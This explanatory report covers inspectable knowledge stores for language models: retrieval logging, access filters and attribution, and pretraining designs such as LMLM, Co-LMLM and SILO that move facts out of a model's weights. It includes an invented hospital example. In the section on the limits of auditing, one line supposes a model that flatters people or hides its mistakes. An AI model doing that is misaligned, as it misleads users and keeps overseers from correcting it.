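# Auditing and access control through an inspectable knowledge store for language models

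## What an inspectable knowledge store is

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Most of what a typical model can state about the world comes from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training text well. The weights determine how the model computes, and they also hold whatever it can state without looking anything up.

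A knowledge store, also called a datastore or knowledge base, is a collection of human-readable entries kept outside a language model, which the model uses while answering. The entries can be whole documents, short passages or single facts. Retrieval is the step that selects entries and passes them to the model. A retrieval log records who asked, what the system looked up, which entries came back and when. People who work on AI safety and data governance are interested in these stores because organisations have long experience restricting access to documents and checking who has read them, but very little experience doing the same with a model's billions of parameters.

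### Where a fact can sit

A language model with no store attached answers a factual question, such as when a university opened, from its weights. No labelled slot in the weights holds the year, and the same numbers encode both facts and grammar. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CO-LMLM* that this makes a single fact hard to attribute, edit or remove.

Facts do take up room in a model's weights, though. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings of symbols, which have no pattern to learn, so any success at predicting them must be memorisation. The models memorised at most about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights). If that figure carries over to larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention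 a model of that size trained on roughly 7 terabytes of text, so it must discard nearly all of the detail.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, calculates how much information a model needs to store a founding year. General knowledge narrows the year to about 500 candidates, and picking one of them takes about 9 bits, which cannot be compressed further. Li tested 93 open-weight models on obscure factual questions and found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, whereas the model size needed for a given level of reasoning skill has been shrinking.

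Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, adds a store and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A RAG system finds passages that seem relevant to the question and pastes them into the model's input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word chunks and gave the model the best five or ten for each question. They called the weights "parametric memory" and the Wikipedia index "non-parametric memory". They noted as an advantage that people can directly revise the knowledge in the index and inspect what the model accessed.

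A RAG model still has everything it learned in training. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that the model correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer. When they gave the underlying model the words "The Sun" without any passages, it completed the Hemingway title "The Sun Also Rises".

A third design tries to keep specific facts out of the weights from the start. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, illustrate it with a sentence about Napoleon's birth. The weights hold the general knowledge that a person has a mother and was born somewhere on some day, while a database holds Napoleon's birth date, birthplace and mother's name. The database has 54.6 million entries of the form (entity, relation) → value, such as (Napoleon, birth date) → 15 August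 1769. When the model needs such a fact mid-sentence, it writes a query naming the entity and the relation, receives the value, and continues the sentence. Moving facts into the database is called externalisation, and the models are called LMLMs (the first two letters stood for "large memory" and in later work for "limited memory"). During training, the model does not have to learn to predict the looked-up values.

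Feldman and colleagues' system searches using the model's current internal state, a long list of numbers, instead of having the model write out an entity and relation. The search still returns readable text with a link to its source document. The store is larger, with about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, or 2.2 billion with general web text added. A log of this system can show which entry came back and at which point in the answer, but a person can't interpret the query itself.

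The LMLM is close to a goal that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls the "cognitive core", a small model of perhaps a billion parameters that keeps the ability to think and some basic knowledge. Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that such models would have "less memory so that they have to look things up". Goedecke notes in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* that the idea predates Karpathy's use of it and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has named it as a company goal.

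Some recent models contain what looks like a knowledge store but is unreadable. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a huge table inside the network, built at the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University. At each position in the text, the software runs the last two or three tokens through a hash, a fixed arithmetic rule that turns them into row numbers. It reads those rows, and a gate (a number between 0 and 1) scales them by how well they fit the context before they enter the model's computation. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) gives layers 2 and 15 of a 36-layer network as a typical placement.

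Engram's purpose is efficiency. Cheng and colleagues report that a 100-billion-parameter table can be kept in ordinary computer memory with a slowdown of less than 3%, and that their model beat a comparison model of equal size and training compute on tests of both knowledge and reasoning. But each row is a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and unrelated phrases can share a row, so a log of every row the model used would not show what information it drew on. Feldman and colleagues class Engram among the memories that are "not directly inspectable or editable", and this report does not count it as a knowledge store.

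*From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a design that uses readable text only during training. One copy of a model reads retrieved passages alongside the input, while a second copy reads the input without them. Training adjusts an added memory module until the second copy's predictions match those of the first. The resulting system answers without consulting the passages, which saves storage and time but also means there is no lookup to record.

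### One lookup, step by step

The following example is invented, including the scores and document numbers. A hospital runs a RAG assistant over a store of its own medicines documents. One entry, GEN-07, comes from the antibiotic protocol and gives the adult dose of gentamicin. Only clinical staff may see it. Another entry, LEAF-31, comes from a patient leaflet that anyone may read. It describes what the drug is for and refers patients to the ward team for questions about doses. A nurse types "What is the adult dose of gentamicin?" A few minutes later, a visitor types the same question at a terminal in the lobby.

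1. **Query.** An embedding model, a small network whose only job is to turn text into vectors, converts the question into a vector *q*. It places texts with similar meanings close together. The nurse and the visitor get the same *q*.
2. **Access filter.** The software checks who is asking and narrows the search to the entries that person may see. For the nurse that is the whole collection, for the visitor only the public part.
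3. **Similarity search.** The hospital has already computed a vector *d* for every entry. The software scores each permitted entry against the question, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, cos(*q*, *d*) = *q*·*d* / (|*q*||*d*|). A score near 1 means that the vectors point almost the same way. With millions of entries the software uses an index that finds the closest ones approximately, without comparing them all.
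4. **Entries returned.** The top few entries come back, provided that they clear a minimum score. The hospital uses 0.6, the cut-off that Zhao and colleagues chose for their database. The nurse's search returns GEN-07 at 0.84 and LEAF-31 at 0.71. The visitor's returns LEAF-31 alone.
5. **Answer.** The software fills in a prompt template, which is a fixed set of instructions with gaps for the question and the entries, and passes the result to the language model. The nurse gets a dose with a citation to GEN-07. The visitor gets a description of the drug and a suggestion to ask the ward team.
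6. **Log record.** The software writes down what happened.

| Field | Nurse | Visitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record number | 50213 | 50219 |
| Time | 3 March, 14:02:11 | 3 March, 14:10:46 |
| Caller | Staff account 2207 | Lobby terminal, no sign-in |
| Access filter | Clinical and public | Public only |
| Question | What is the adult dose of gentamicin? | What is the adult dose of gentamicin? |
| Collection searched | Medicines | Medicines |
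| Entries and scores | GEN-07 (0.84), LEAF-31 (0.71) | LEAF-31 (0.71) |
| Source documents | Antibiotic protocol, patient leaflet | Patient leaflet |
| Text of the entries | Both, in full | Leaflet entry, in full |
| Final prompt | Template 9 with question and both entries | Template 9 with question and leaflet entry |
| Embedding model | Version 3 | Version 3 |
| Language model | Name, version, settings | Name, version, settings |
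| Answer | "5 mg per kg of body weight once a day, adjusted for kidney function [GEN-07]" | "Gentamicin is an antibiotic. Please ask the ward team about doses [LEAF-31]" |

*ragR* (2026) describes a working R package that keeps similar records. For each exchange, it saves an identifier, the question, the final prompt, the answer, the collection, the identifiers and full texts of the retrieved chunks, the names of both models and a timestamp. These records are meant to let developers score the quality of answers afterwards, and the listed fields don't include the person asking or the similarity scores.

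*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "retrieval provenance" for the record of which chunks the system retrieved, from which documents, with what scores and under which access filter. It also calls for recording the prompt, the template and the model configuration, since the answer depends on all of them. The record should also include the version of the embedding model, because a different model arranges texts differently. If a hospital moves to a new version, a score of 0.84 in an old record no longer means the same thing as in a new one.

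Parts of this are commercially available. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer some form of retrieval provenance and citation logging. All three also offer a way to identify callers and trace their requests, which Ansari treats as a separate mechanism. A hospital that wanted the whole table above might therefore have to join records from two systems.

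The other designs would leave different records of the nurse's question. An LMLM like the one Zhao and colleagues built would begin its sentence, write a query such as (gentamicin, adult dose), and receive a single value, so the log would link one entry to one place in the answer. The RAG record links the whole answer to two passages, and only the citation the model wrote links the dose to GEN-07. If a model answered from its weights, the log would contain only the question, the answer and the settings.

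Advocates of the store say that because each entry is a separate, readable, numbered item, the store allows four things that weights do not: logging, attribution, restriction and review. Logging lets the hospital record each time GEN-07 is retrieved and for whom. Attribution lets someone who doubts the dose in an answer trace it to the entry and then to the page of the protocol. Restriction lets the hospital include GEN-07 in the nurse's search and exclude it from the visitor's. Review lets a pharmacist read through the entries before anyone asks about them, correct a wrong dose or delete an outdated page, and have the change apply to the next question without retraining the model.

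## The safety argument and the conditions it depends on

The argument that readable entries let people trace and limit the information a system uses is older than language models. In the 1970s, researchers made a similar argument for expert systems, which were programs that gave specialist advice by applying rules collected from human experts.

### MYCIN and the strategy behind its rules

An expert system kept its knowledge in a readable list of rules, and a separate program, the inference engine, decided which rule to apply next. A Stanford team built one such system, MYCIN, to diagnose serious infections and recommend antibiotics. Under one of its rules, if the patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial and the patient is taking corticosteroids, then there is some evidence for *E. coli* (with a strength of 0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas* (0.1).

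MYCIN's designers meant it to be readable. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) reports that they wanted a simple, uniform format that was easy to modify, and thought users would expect reasonable explanations as well as good advice. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue that experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule that had prompted it. Typing "WHY" again brought up the next rule in the chain.

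William Clancey, who had joined the project in 1975, tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON, but the rules lacked much of what a student needed. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 journal article, works through several of the rules. One rule bars prescribing tetracycline to children under 8 because the drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN's rules don't include this reason. A doctor who knows it can break the rule when the infection might kill the child.

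The rules also did not state the strategy for reaching a diagnosis. MYCIN first established that there was an infection, then that it was meningitis, then that it was bacterial, and only then considered particular bacteria. This plan was implicit in the order of the conditions inside each rule, so the program could not explain it. Another rule checked that the patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism, to avoid asking about a child's drinking, but nothing in the rule marked the age check as a screening step rather than medical evidence. MYCIN tried competing rules simply in the order someone had entered them, so a doctor reading the explanation could not tell which sequences were deliberate.

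Clancey's remedy was NEOMYCIN, a reworked system with separate, general rules for strategy, such as "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." Building it took many hours of consulting the original authors to work out what they had meant.

MYCIN was an easy case for an auditor because its medical rules were all in the knowledge base and its inference engine was simple enough for Clancey to work out the hidden strategy on paper. When the engine is a language model, billions of learned weights determine which entries it looks up and how it uses them. Even with a perfect record of the entries, an auditor would have less to work with than Clancey had.

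### The argument moves to neural networks

*Facts as Experts* (Verga, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes the knowledge in a language model's weights as "inaccessible to inspection and interpretation". The team, at Google Research, gave a neural network an external memory of facts. To say where Charles Darwin was born, the model looks up (Charles Darwin, born in) and gets "United Kingdom". The researchers added facts about pairs of entities that had never appeared together in the training text, and overwrote other facts to contradict that text. The model could answer from the changed memory without retraining.

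*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) introduced RETRO, a model that searches a text database as it writes. The paper says that retrieval makes privacy problems worse, because a model that can search its whole training set can copy private text directly from it. An operator can delete the text from the database, but deletion does not remove what RETRO's weights have learned from it. The paper therefore suggests adding differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one record can influence the weights, so that private facts would be stored only in the database.

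The RETRO paper also tests a method that needs less training, which freezes an existing model's weights and trains only the new parts that read retrieved text. With retrieval switched off, the model performs exactly as it did before, so it has kept every fact it had.

OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology, compares training to addition. A total of 7 could have come from 1 + 6 or 2 + 5, and training obscures its sources in the same way because it adds together small adjustments from many documents. Keeping the numbers separate preserves them. OpenMined's *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* (2025) proposes that the weights hold what many sources have in common, such as grammar and logic, while facts specific to one source stay in separate stores, whose owners could each decide which answers to support. OpenMined acknowledges that nobody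 has yet shown that networks can separate the two kinds of knowledge, that the specific kind divides neatly by owner, or that the parts combine efficiently. The approach may also reduce performance. In an older experiment on recognising handwritten digits, differential privacy cut accuracy from 98.3% to 90%.

Recent work still aims to make models easy to correct. *Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (2026) proposes a model whose assertions sit in an external store, so that correcting them "means editing claims rather than retraining". Such a model could also report which subjects it covers by reading a description of the store instead of estimating its own competence.

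### Drexler's shared stores

In *Language for Intelligent Machines*, Drexler (2021) proposes that AI systems build up a shared body of knowledge in a language of their own. He calls the units of this language quasilinguistic neural representations. Each is a graph, a set of points joined by links, with a vector at each point. The vectors serve as words and the links as grammar. AI systems would translate human writing into this form, compare and correct the entries, and write new ones.

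In 2022 Drexler described how such stores could help make AI safer. Drexler found it implausible that training a trillion-parameter model is the best way to store a detail like the 824th digit of pi. External stores would hold detailed knowledge, and neural networks would keep common sense and the skills they use constantly. The stores should make AI systems easier to interpret, because the parts of a graph would tend to stand for distinct things. They should also make the systems easier for people to correct, a property called corrigibility. If each concept or rule has its own entry, correcting it is something like editing a statement. Many AI systems that share a store would receive the correction together, whatever their own training had rewarded.

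Drexler's entries would be harder to read than the hospital's. Some would lose detail when translated into English. In the worst case Drexler thought plausible, a person could tell that an entry was about stars rather than molecules, but couldn't understand the information it contained about them. A log of such lookups would show only their topics.

Bengio and Hu make a similar-sounding proposal in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*. They argue for separating a world model, which captures how the world works, from an inference machine, which uses it to answer questions. They expect this to make AI more reliable and better at handling new situations. But they write that the world model is "not restricted to be in an explicit form", and it could be a neural network.

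*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) develops the idea into a design called Scientist AI. Its world model generates causal theories as logical statements, and the design is meant to be interpretable. But its main safety features are that the system should have no goals of its own and should weigh all the plausible theories instead of relying on one. The inference machine is a neural network that learns from examples generated by the world model, so deleting a theory afterwards would not remove what the network had already learned from it.

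Bengio's later work comes a little closer to attribution. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) describes marking verified facts in the training data differently from claims that people made, though the model would still store both in its weights. Bengio and Drexler both want to separate knowledge from the machinery that uses it, but only Drexler argues that people could correct an AI system by editing entries in a store.

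### An objection in principle

One reader of Drexler's 2022 proposal doubted that the division would hold. An unconstrained learning algorithm would probably represent the world in a way too complicated for people to follow. If designers force it to store knowledge as simple graphs of understandable pieces, and the system can still do everything it could do before, the most likely explanation is that training has moved the complicated material into whatever part the designers left unconstrained. To prevent this, designers have to work against an optimisation process, which gets harder as the process becomes more powerful. The reader accepted that the graphs could give a rough picture of what an AI system knows, but did not think they could support detailed guarantees.

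Drexler replied that where knowledge is stored depends on how designers distribute computation, information, training and storage capacity. The objection is based on the idea of a single agent whose behaviour all comes from one learning process. Drexler expected many specialised systems, each with enough capacity for its task but not orders of magnitude more, drawing on a large shared store. Learning to drive, for instance, does not bring deep knowledge of quantum physics.

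MYCIN supports the objection, although people, rather than a training process, wrote its rules. The program needed a strategy, but the rule format had no place for one, so the rule writers put it into the order of the conditions.

For plain facts, Drexler's reply is stronger, at least where the model is small. Li estimated that a founding year takes 9 bits to store. At that rate, the 2.2 billion entries in the larger store built by Feldman and colleagues come to about 20 billion bits. Their larger model has 360 million parameters and could memorise about 1.3 billion bits, given the limit of 3.6 bits per parameter reported by Morris and colleagues. Many entries repeat the same fact, so the gap is narrower than these figures suggest, but a model of that size probably could not memorise most of the store. At the same limit, a model with 8 billion parameters could memorise all of it.

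Capacity limits alone therefore cannot keep facts out of large models, so the training method has to help. The objection assumes that training rewards a model for storing hidden knowledge, but an LMLM gets no direct reward for predicting a looked-up value, which removes much of the pressure to memorise it.

The objection still holds for skills and strategy. Drexler's design deliberately leaves the most heavily used skills in neural networks, and the reply includes no account of how people would inspect them. The reply also depends on developers keeping each system small and specialised, whereas the best-known language models are large and general. A store could give people a good deal of control over facts in the kind of system Drexler describes, but a developer can include a store without building the system that way.

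### Five conditions

For a retrieval log to show where a model's information came from, and for permissions to bind, five things have to be true:

1. The facts are not also in the weights.
2. The retrieved entries caused the answer.
3. The system checks and logs every access to the store.
4. People can read both the entries and the queries.
5. The behaviour that people are worried about depends on the store.

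**Facts in the weights.** Write *x* for the question, *R* for the set of retrieved entries, *y* for an answer and *k* for the facts that training has left in the weights. The condition is that

P(*y* | *x*, *R*, *k*) = P(*y* | *x*, *R*, *k′*) for every *k* and *k′*.

The equation means that, given the question and the retrieved entries, the answer does not depend on facts held elsewhere. For example, the hospital could train two copies of its model on texts that differ only in the gentamicin dose, 5 mg per kg for one copy and 3 for the other. If the equation holds, both copies give the nurse the same answer when they receive GEN-07. They also give the visitor the same answer when they receive only the leaflet, so the visitor can't extract either dose. Both copies still need English and arithmetic from their weights, and the distinction between a fact and a skill is not always clear.

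Ordinary RAG does not meet this condition. Lewis and colleagues' model, for example, answered questions that no retrieved passage covered. *Evolve* (2026) describes a small model with an external store, where the prompt either confines the model to the retrieved text or lets it add facts from its weights. The system retrieves in both cases because small models are bad at detecting gaps in their own knowledge. But an instruction does not remove facts from the weights, and it works only as long as the model follows it.

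**Cause.** An entry *e* contributed to the answer if removing it changes the answer's probability:

P(*y* | *x*, *R*) ≠ P(*y* | *x*, *R* \ {*e*}).

The size of the change matters. Suppose the model answers "5 mg per kg" with probability 0.95 when it has GEN-07. If the probability drops to 0.02 without the entry, GEN-07 was decisive. If it drops only to 0.93, the model would almost certainly have given the same dose anyway, and an auditor can learn little from its citation about where the dose came from. When two entries state the same dose, removing either one may change nothing while removing both changes a lot, so an auditor also has to try removing groups of entries.

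An entry can pass this test even when the weights hold the same fact. GEN-07 might raise the probability of the right dose from 0.6 to 0.95. The nurse's citation would then point to a real influence, but hiding the entry from the visitor would not keep the dose secret.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal use, and it requires a foolproof way of identifying who is making each request. The paper also advises skepticism about saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since permissions change. If a hospital's software saved its answer to a nurse and reused it when a visitor typed the same question, it would skip the check. Training a model on the store's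 contents skips the check permanently, because the copy in the weights has no permissions attached.

Saltzer and Schroeder put less trust in logs. A tamper-proof record of who used a file can help expose a breach, but they warn that a clever attacker may be able to erase the evidence. They also discuss what happens after a permitted access. The ADEPT system labelled each output file with the highest secrecy level of any of its inputs. A hospital using this method would mark the nurse's answer "clinical staff only" because the model had read GEN-07.

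Feldman and colleagues argue that externalisation helps auditing "if the pathways for using knowledge remain legible". Their own system only partly meets this condition, because its entries are readable but its queries are not. An auditor can guess what the model was looking for when the search finds the right entry, but when it finds the wrong one, the best evidence is the query, which the auditor can't read.

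The number of entries also makes auditing difficult. Reading all 240 million entries in the Wikipedia store, at one every ten seconds, day and night, would take one person about 76 years. A readable entry can still be hard to understand, as the students who met MYCIN's tetracycline rule would have found. In his 1993 retrospective, *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey concluded that "glass box design" is a relation between a system and the practices of the people around it. An outside auditor may get little from the entry on gentamicin even if it is clear to a pharmacist.

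The safety argument applies only to behavior that depends on entries in the store. The hospital can restrict an entry to keep a visitor from learning a dose, or correct one to keep the model from repeating an outdated protocol. But if the model flatters people or hides its mistakes, there may be no entry to change. Bengio and Hu use Go to show how little of a system's ability may lie in its explicit knowledge. The game has a few simple rules, but playing at champion level takes a very large neural network. An auditor could log every lookup of those rules and still not know why the program chose a particular move.

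## Pretraining experiments that move facts out of the weights

Ordinary RAG fails the first condition because the model learns its facts before anyone attaches a store. Since 2023, researchers have tried to meet the condition by changing what the model learns during pretraining. An early system, SILO, sorts whole documents by copyright status and trains only on the low-risk ones. The later LMLM and Co-LMLM train on every document but leave names, dates and other specifics to the store.

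### Sorting documents by licence

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) set out to reduce the legal risk of training on copyrighted text. They collected 228 billion tokens of public-domain and permissively licensed text, much of it court decisions, computer code and scientific papers, and trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models on different portions of it. They put riskier text, such as news, recent books and private emails, in a store that the models use only at inference.

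SILO's more successful retrieval method works one token at a time. In advance, software runs the model over the stored text and saves, for every token, a vector that represents the words before it. When the model is about to write a token, the software finds the saved vectors closest to the current one. The tokens that came next in those stored passages form one set of predictions, in which closer matches count for more. The weights supply another set, and the system mixes the two:

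P(*y* | *x*) = λ P_weights(*y* | *x*) + (1 − λ) P_store(*y* | *x*)

Here *x* is the text so far, *y* is a possible next token and λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.7 and the next word should be "Azkaban", the prison in the Harry Potter novels. If the weights give the word a probability of 0.02 and the store gives it 0.6, the mixture gives it 0.014 + 0.18 = 0.194, about 93% of which comes from the store. An auditor can calculate this share for every token, but not in a RAG system that pastes passages into a prompt.

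Min and colleagues evaluated the models by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. They compared SILO with Pythia, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, a large collection that includes a lot of copyrighted text. The SILO model in this test had trained on a 99.6-billion-token portion of SILO's training collection, mostly code and legal text. On eight kinds of text that SILO's training data covered poorly or only in part, SILO without a store had an average perplexity of 19.0, against 11.3 for Pythia. The store lowered SILO's perplexity to 12.0, closing about 90% of the gap. Pasting retrieved passages into the input, as RAG does, closed only 27%.

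The benefit varied a lot between kinds of text. On clinical notes, SILO with its store easily beat Pythia, with a perplexity of 6.6 against 13.1, but on books the store closed only 28% of the gap. The set-up also favoured the store, because each kind of text had its own store drawn from the same source as the test passages. For example, SILO predicted clinical notes by consulting other clinical notes. A single store for all eight kinds of text might have done worse.

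The team then tested removal with the seven Harry Potter novels. They measured SILO's perplexity on each novel twice, once with the other six in the store and once with none of the seven.

| System | Average perplexity on the seven novels |
| --- | --- |
| SILO, no store | 17.4 |
| SILO, store of other books | 16.5 |
| SILO, store including the other six novels | 12.9 |
| Pythia, no store | 10.1 |

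Removing the novels undid 3.6 points of a 4.5-point improvement, and other books in the store accounted for the rest. This is good evidence that removing a text from the store removes its benefit, provided the model never trained on that text. However, perplexity on a novel is an indirect measure of knowledge, and the test did not include asking SILO factual questions, such as who Harry Potter's friends are.

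SILO also separates data by document, but the same fact often appears in many documents. Its training data included discussions from the technology forum Hacker News, whose users may well mention Harry Potter. In the hospital example, keeping the antibiotic protocol out of training would guarantee that the model had not learned the gentamicin dose from the protocol, but the model could still have learned it from a public-domain medical paper. To keep a fact out of the weights, developers have to deal with every occurrence of it in the training data.

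### Masking facts inside a sentence

LMLM tries to move facts out of the weights by marking them in the training text. Zhao and colleagues began by having GPT-4o annotate a small set of passages. In a sentence about Beyoncé's birth, for instance, GPT-4o inserted a lookup just before the date. The lookup contained an entity (her full name), a relation ("Birth Date") and a value (September 4, 1981).

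GPT-4o could see the whole passage, so it sometimes wrote queries that depended on later sentences. A model that writes from left to right could not learn to produce such queries. To spot them, the team trained a second model and discarded the queries whose entity or relation was hardest to predict. The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the cleaned examples and used it to annotate about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

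The annotation produced both the training text and the database, whose 54.6 million entries contain 9.5 million distinct entities, 16.2 million distinct values and 8.5 million distinct relations. There are so many relations because the annotating model worded them without a fixed vocabulary. To hide every date of birth, an administrator would have to find every wording of that relation.

The finished model starts each lookup with a marker and puts a separator between the entity and the relation. If no entry is similar enough to the query, the software returns "unknown".

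In training, a model's loss is a number that measures how badly it predicted the text, and the computer adjusts the weights to reduce it. LMLM's loss is

L(θ) = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁; θ), summed over every position *t* that is not in *V*.

Here θ denotes the weights and *x*ₜ the token at position *t*. The set *V* contains the positions of the returned values and of the marker that closes each lookup. Researchers call this a masked loss because the sum omits the positions in *V*. The entity and the relation are not in *V*, so the model still learns to write queries.

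The training text for Napoleon contains the birth date twice, once as the value the lookup returned and once in the original Wikipedia sentence that follows. Only the first copy is in *V*. The second counts towards the loss, but the model only has to copy it from the lookup result.

As a hypothetical example, if a standard model gives the date a probability of 0.001, its loss there is −ln(0.001), or about 6.9, and training reduces the loss by storing the date in the weights. If an LMLM copies the date with a probability of 0.99, its loss is only about 0.01, so memorising the date would barely reduce it.

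Zhao and colleagues checked this on questions and answers about fictional authors. A model trained on the answers in the ordinary way soon predicted them well. With the masked loss, the model predicted the returned values poorly throughout training, which suggests that it was not memorising them.

The team compared LMLMs with standard models of the same size trained on the same text without lookups. FactScore measures the percentage of individual claims in a model's short biographies that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model completes 11,615 statements that are missing their last word or phrase. The largest LMLM, with 382 million parameters, scored 31.9 on FactScore and 58.1 on T-REx. Its standard counterpart scored 14.0 and 52.0, and Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0 and 60.5.

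The researchers raised the probability of the LMLMs' lookup markers in the biography test and forced a lookup at the blank in T-REx. Without these interventions, the models might have queried the database less often, leaving fewer lookups for a log to record.

### Searching with a vector

Co-LMLM, which Feldman and colleagues released in July 2026, looks up facts using the model's internal state. To start a lookup, the model writes a special token called FACT. The query is the hidden state at that token, which is the set of numbers the network's last layer computes from the text so far. If the best match has a similarity of at least 0.7, the software inserts its text and the model restates the fact in its own sentence. Otherwise, the model continues from its weights.

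The entries can be any short piece of text, such as "author of contemporary fiction", and don't have to fit the pattern of entity, relation and value. The team had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro mark such pieces in 60,000 documents and write a question that each one answers. Two smaller models learned to do the same and annotated the rest of the training text.

The questions teach the model how to search. Call the hidden state at a FACT token *f*, and call the model's vector for the matching question *q*. Training handles a batch of *B* such pairs at a time and rewards the model for placing each *f* closer to its own question than to the others:

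ℓ(*f*ᵢ → *q*ᵢ) = log [ exp(*f*ᵢ·*q*ᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(*f*ᵢ·*q*ₖ / τ) ]

The fraction is the probability of picking the right question out of the batch. The constant τ is 0.07, small enough that a question whose score is 0.1 higher gets about four times the weight. A second term, ℓ(*q*ᵢ → *f*ᵢ), does the same in the other direction. The search loss averages both terms over the batch:

L_search = −(1 / 2*B*) Σᵢ [ ℓ(*f*ᵢ → *q*ᵢ) + ℓ(*q*ᵢ → *f*ᵢ) ]

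The full training loss is L = L_text + 0.25 × L_search, where L_text is a masked loss like LMLM's. L_text leaves out the text of each fact and the closing marker but includes the FACT token, since the model has to learn when to look something up.

To build the store, the software runs the trained model over the annotated text again and saves the hidden state at every FACT token as a key, with the marked text as its value. The web text in the larger, 2.2-billion-entry store came from 90 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The larger store greatly improved predictions on ordinary web text but did not help on a simplified version of Wikipedia, whose facts the 240-million-entry store already mostly covered.

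The team trained models with 135 million and 360 million parameters, and rebuilt LMLM at both sizes with better annotations and a store of about 145 million entries. The 360-million-parameter Co-LMLM trained on FineWeb-Edu did best on most tests. It answered 50.6% of the questions in PopQA about little-known people and works, compared with 18.9% for a standard model trained on the same text. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 36.9% and the standard model scored 18.6%. The rebuilt LMLM of the same size, trained only on Wikipedia, scored 26.6% on PopQA and 15.6% on TriviaQA.

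The same Co-LMLM scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 deliberately difficult questions. Feldman and colleagues note that this is about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and above Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 2. These commercial models date from 2024 and 2025, so the result does not show that Co-LMLM can match the best current ones. The benchmark is also meant to measure what a model can answer from its weights, so the leaderboard compares Co-LMLM, which has a knowledge store, with models that don't.

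A more informative comparison is with RAG, for which the researchers gave the standard 360-million-parameter model four retrieved Wikipedia passages per question. This model scored 15.3% on SimpleQA and 33.9% on PopQA, well below Co-LMLM, but it beat Co-LMLM on TriviaQA, with 42.5%, and on T-REx, with 86.4% against 54.5%. Co-LMLM is therefore more accurate than RAG only on certain kinds of question. The stronger reason to prefer it would be that its weights hold fewer facts.

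### How much stays in the weights

Feldman and colleagues prevented each Co-LMLM from producing the FACT token, so it had to answer from its weights alone. Scores are percentages, and "FW" marks models also trained on FineWeb-Edu.

| Test | Model size | Standard model | Co-LMLM with store | Co-LMLM, store blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 135M | 6.4 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| TriviaQA | 360M | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
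| TriviaQA | 360M, FW | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA | 135M | 15.2 | 47.3 | 15.4 |
| PopQA | 360M | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| PopQA | 360M, FW | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA | 135M | 0.1 | 18.2 | 1.0 |
| SimpleQA | 360M | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| SimpleQA | 360M, FW | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| T-REx | 135M | 38.2 | 40.5 | 21.7 |
| T-REx | 360M | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| T-REx | 360M, FW | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
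| FactScore | 135M | 10.4 | 35.0 | 18.0 |
| FactScore | 360M | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |
| FactScore | 360M, FW | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The team concludes that training has moved factual knowledge from the weights to the store. The FineWeb-Edu model's TriviaQA results support this, as its score falls from 36.9 to 9.2, half the standard model's score. On T-REx, however, it falls only from 54.5 to 33.3, two thirds of the standard model's 50.5. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern when they disconnected the database from their largest LMLM. It scored 38.5 on T-REx, against 52.0 for the standard model, and they acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights.

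Some of these correct answers are probably guesses. One T-REx item reads "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", and the missing word is "actor". A model that had never been trained on text about Sahni could get this right by naming a common profession. Neither team measured how often guessing works. If guessing were worth 25 points, memory would account for about 8 points of the blocked model's score and 25 of the standard model's. The blocked model would then have memorised about a third as many facts as the standard model, rather than two thirds.

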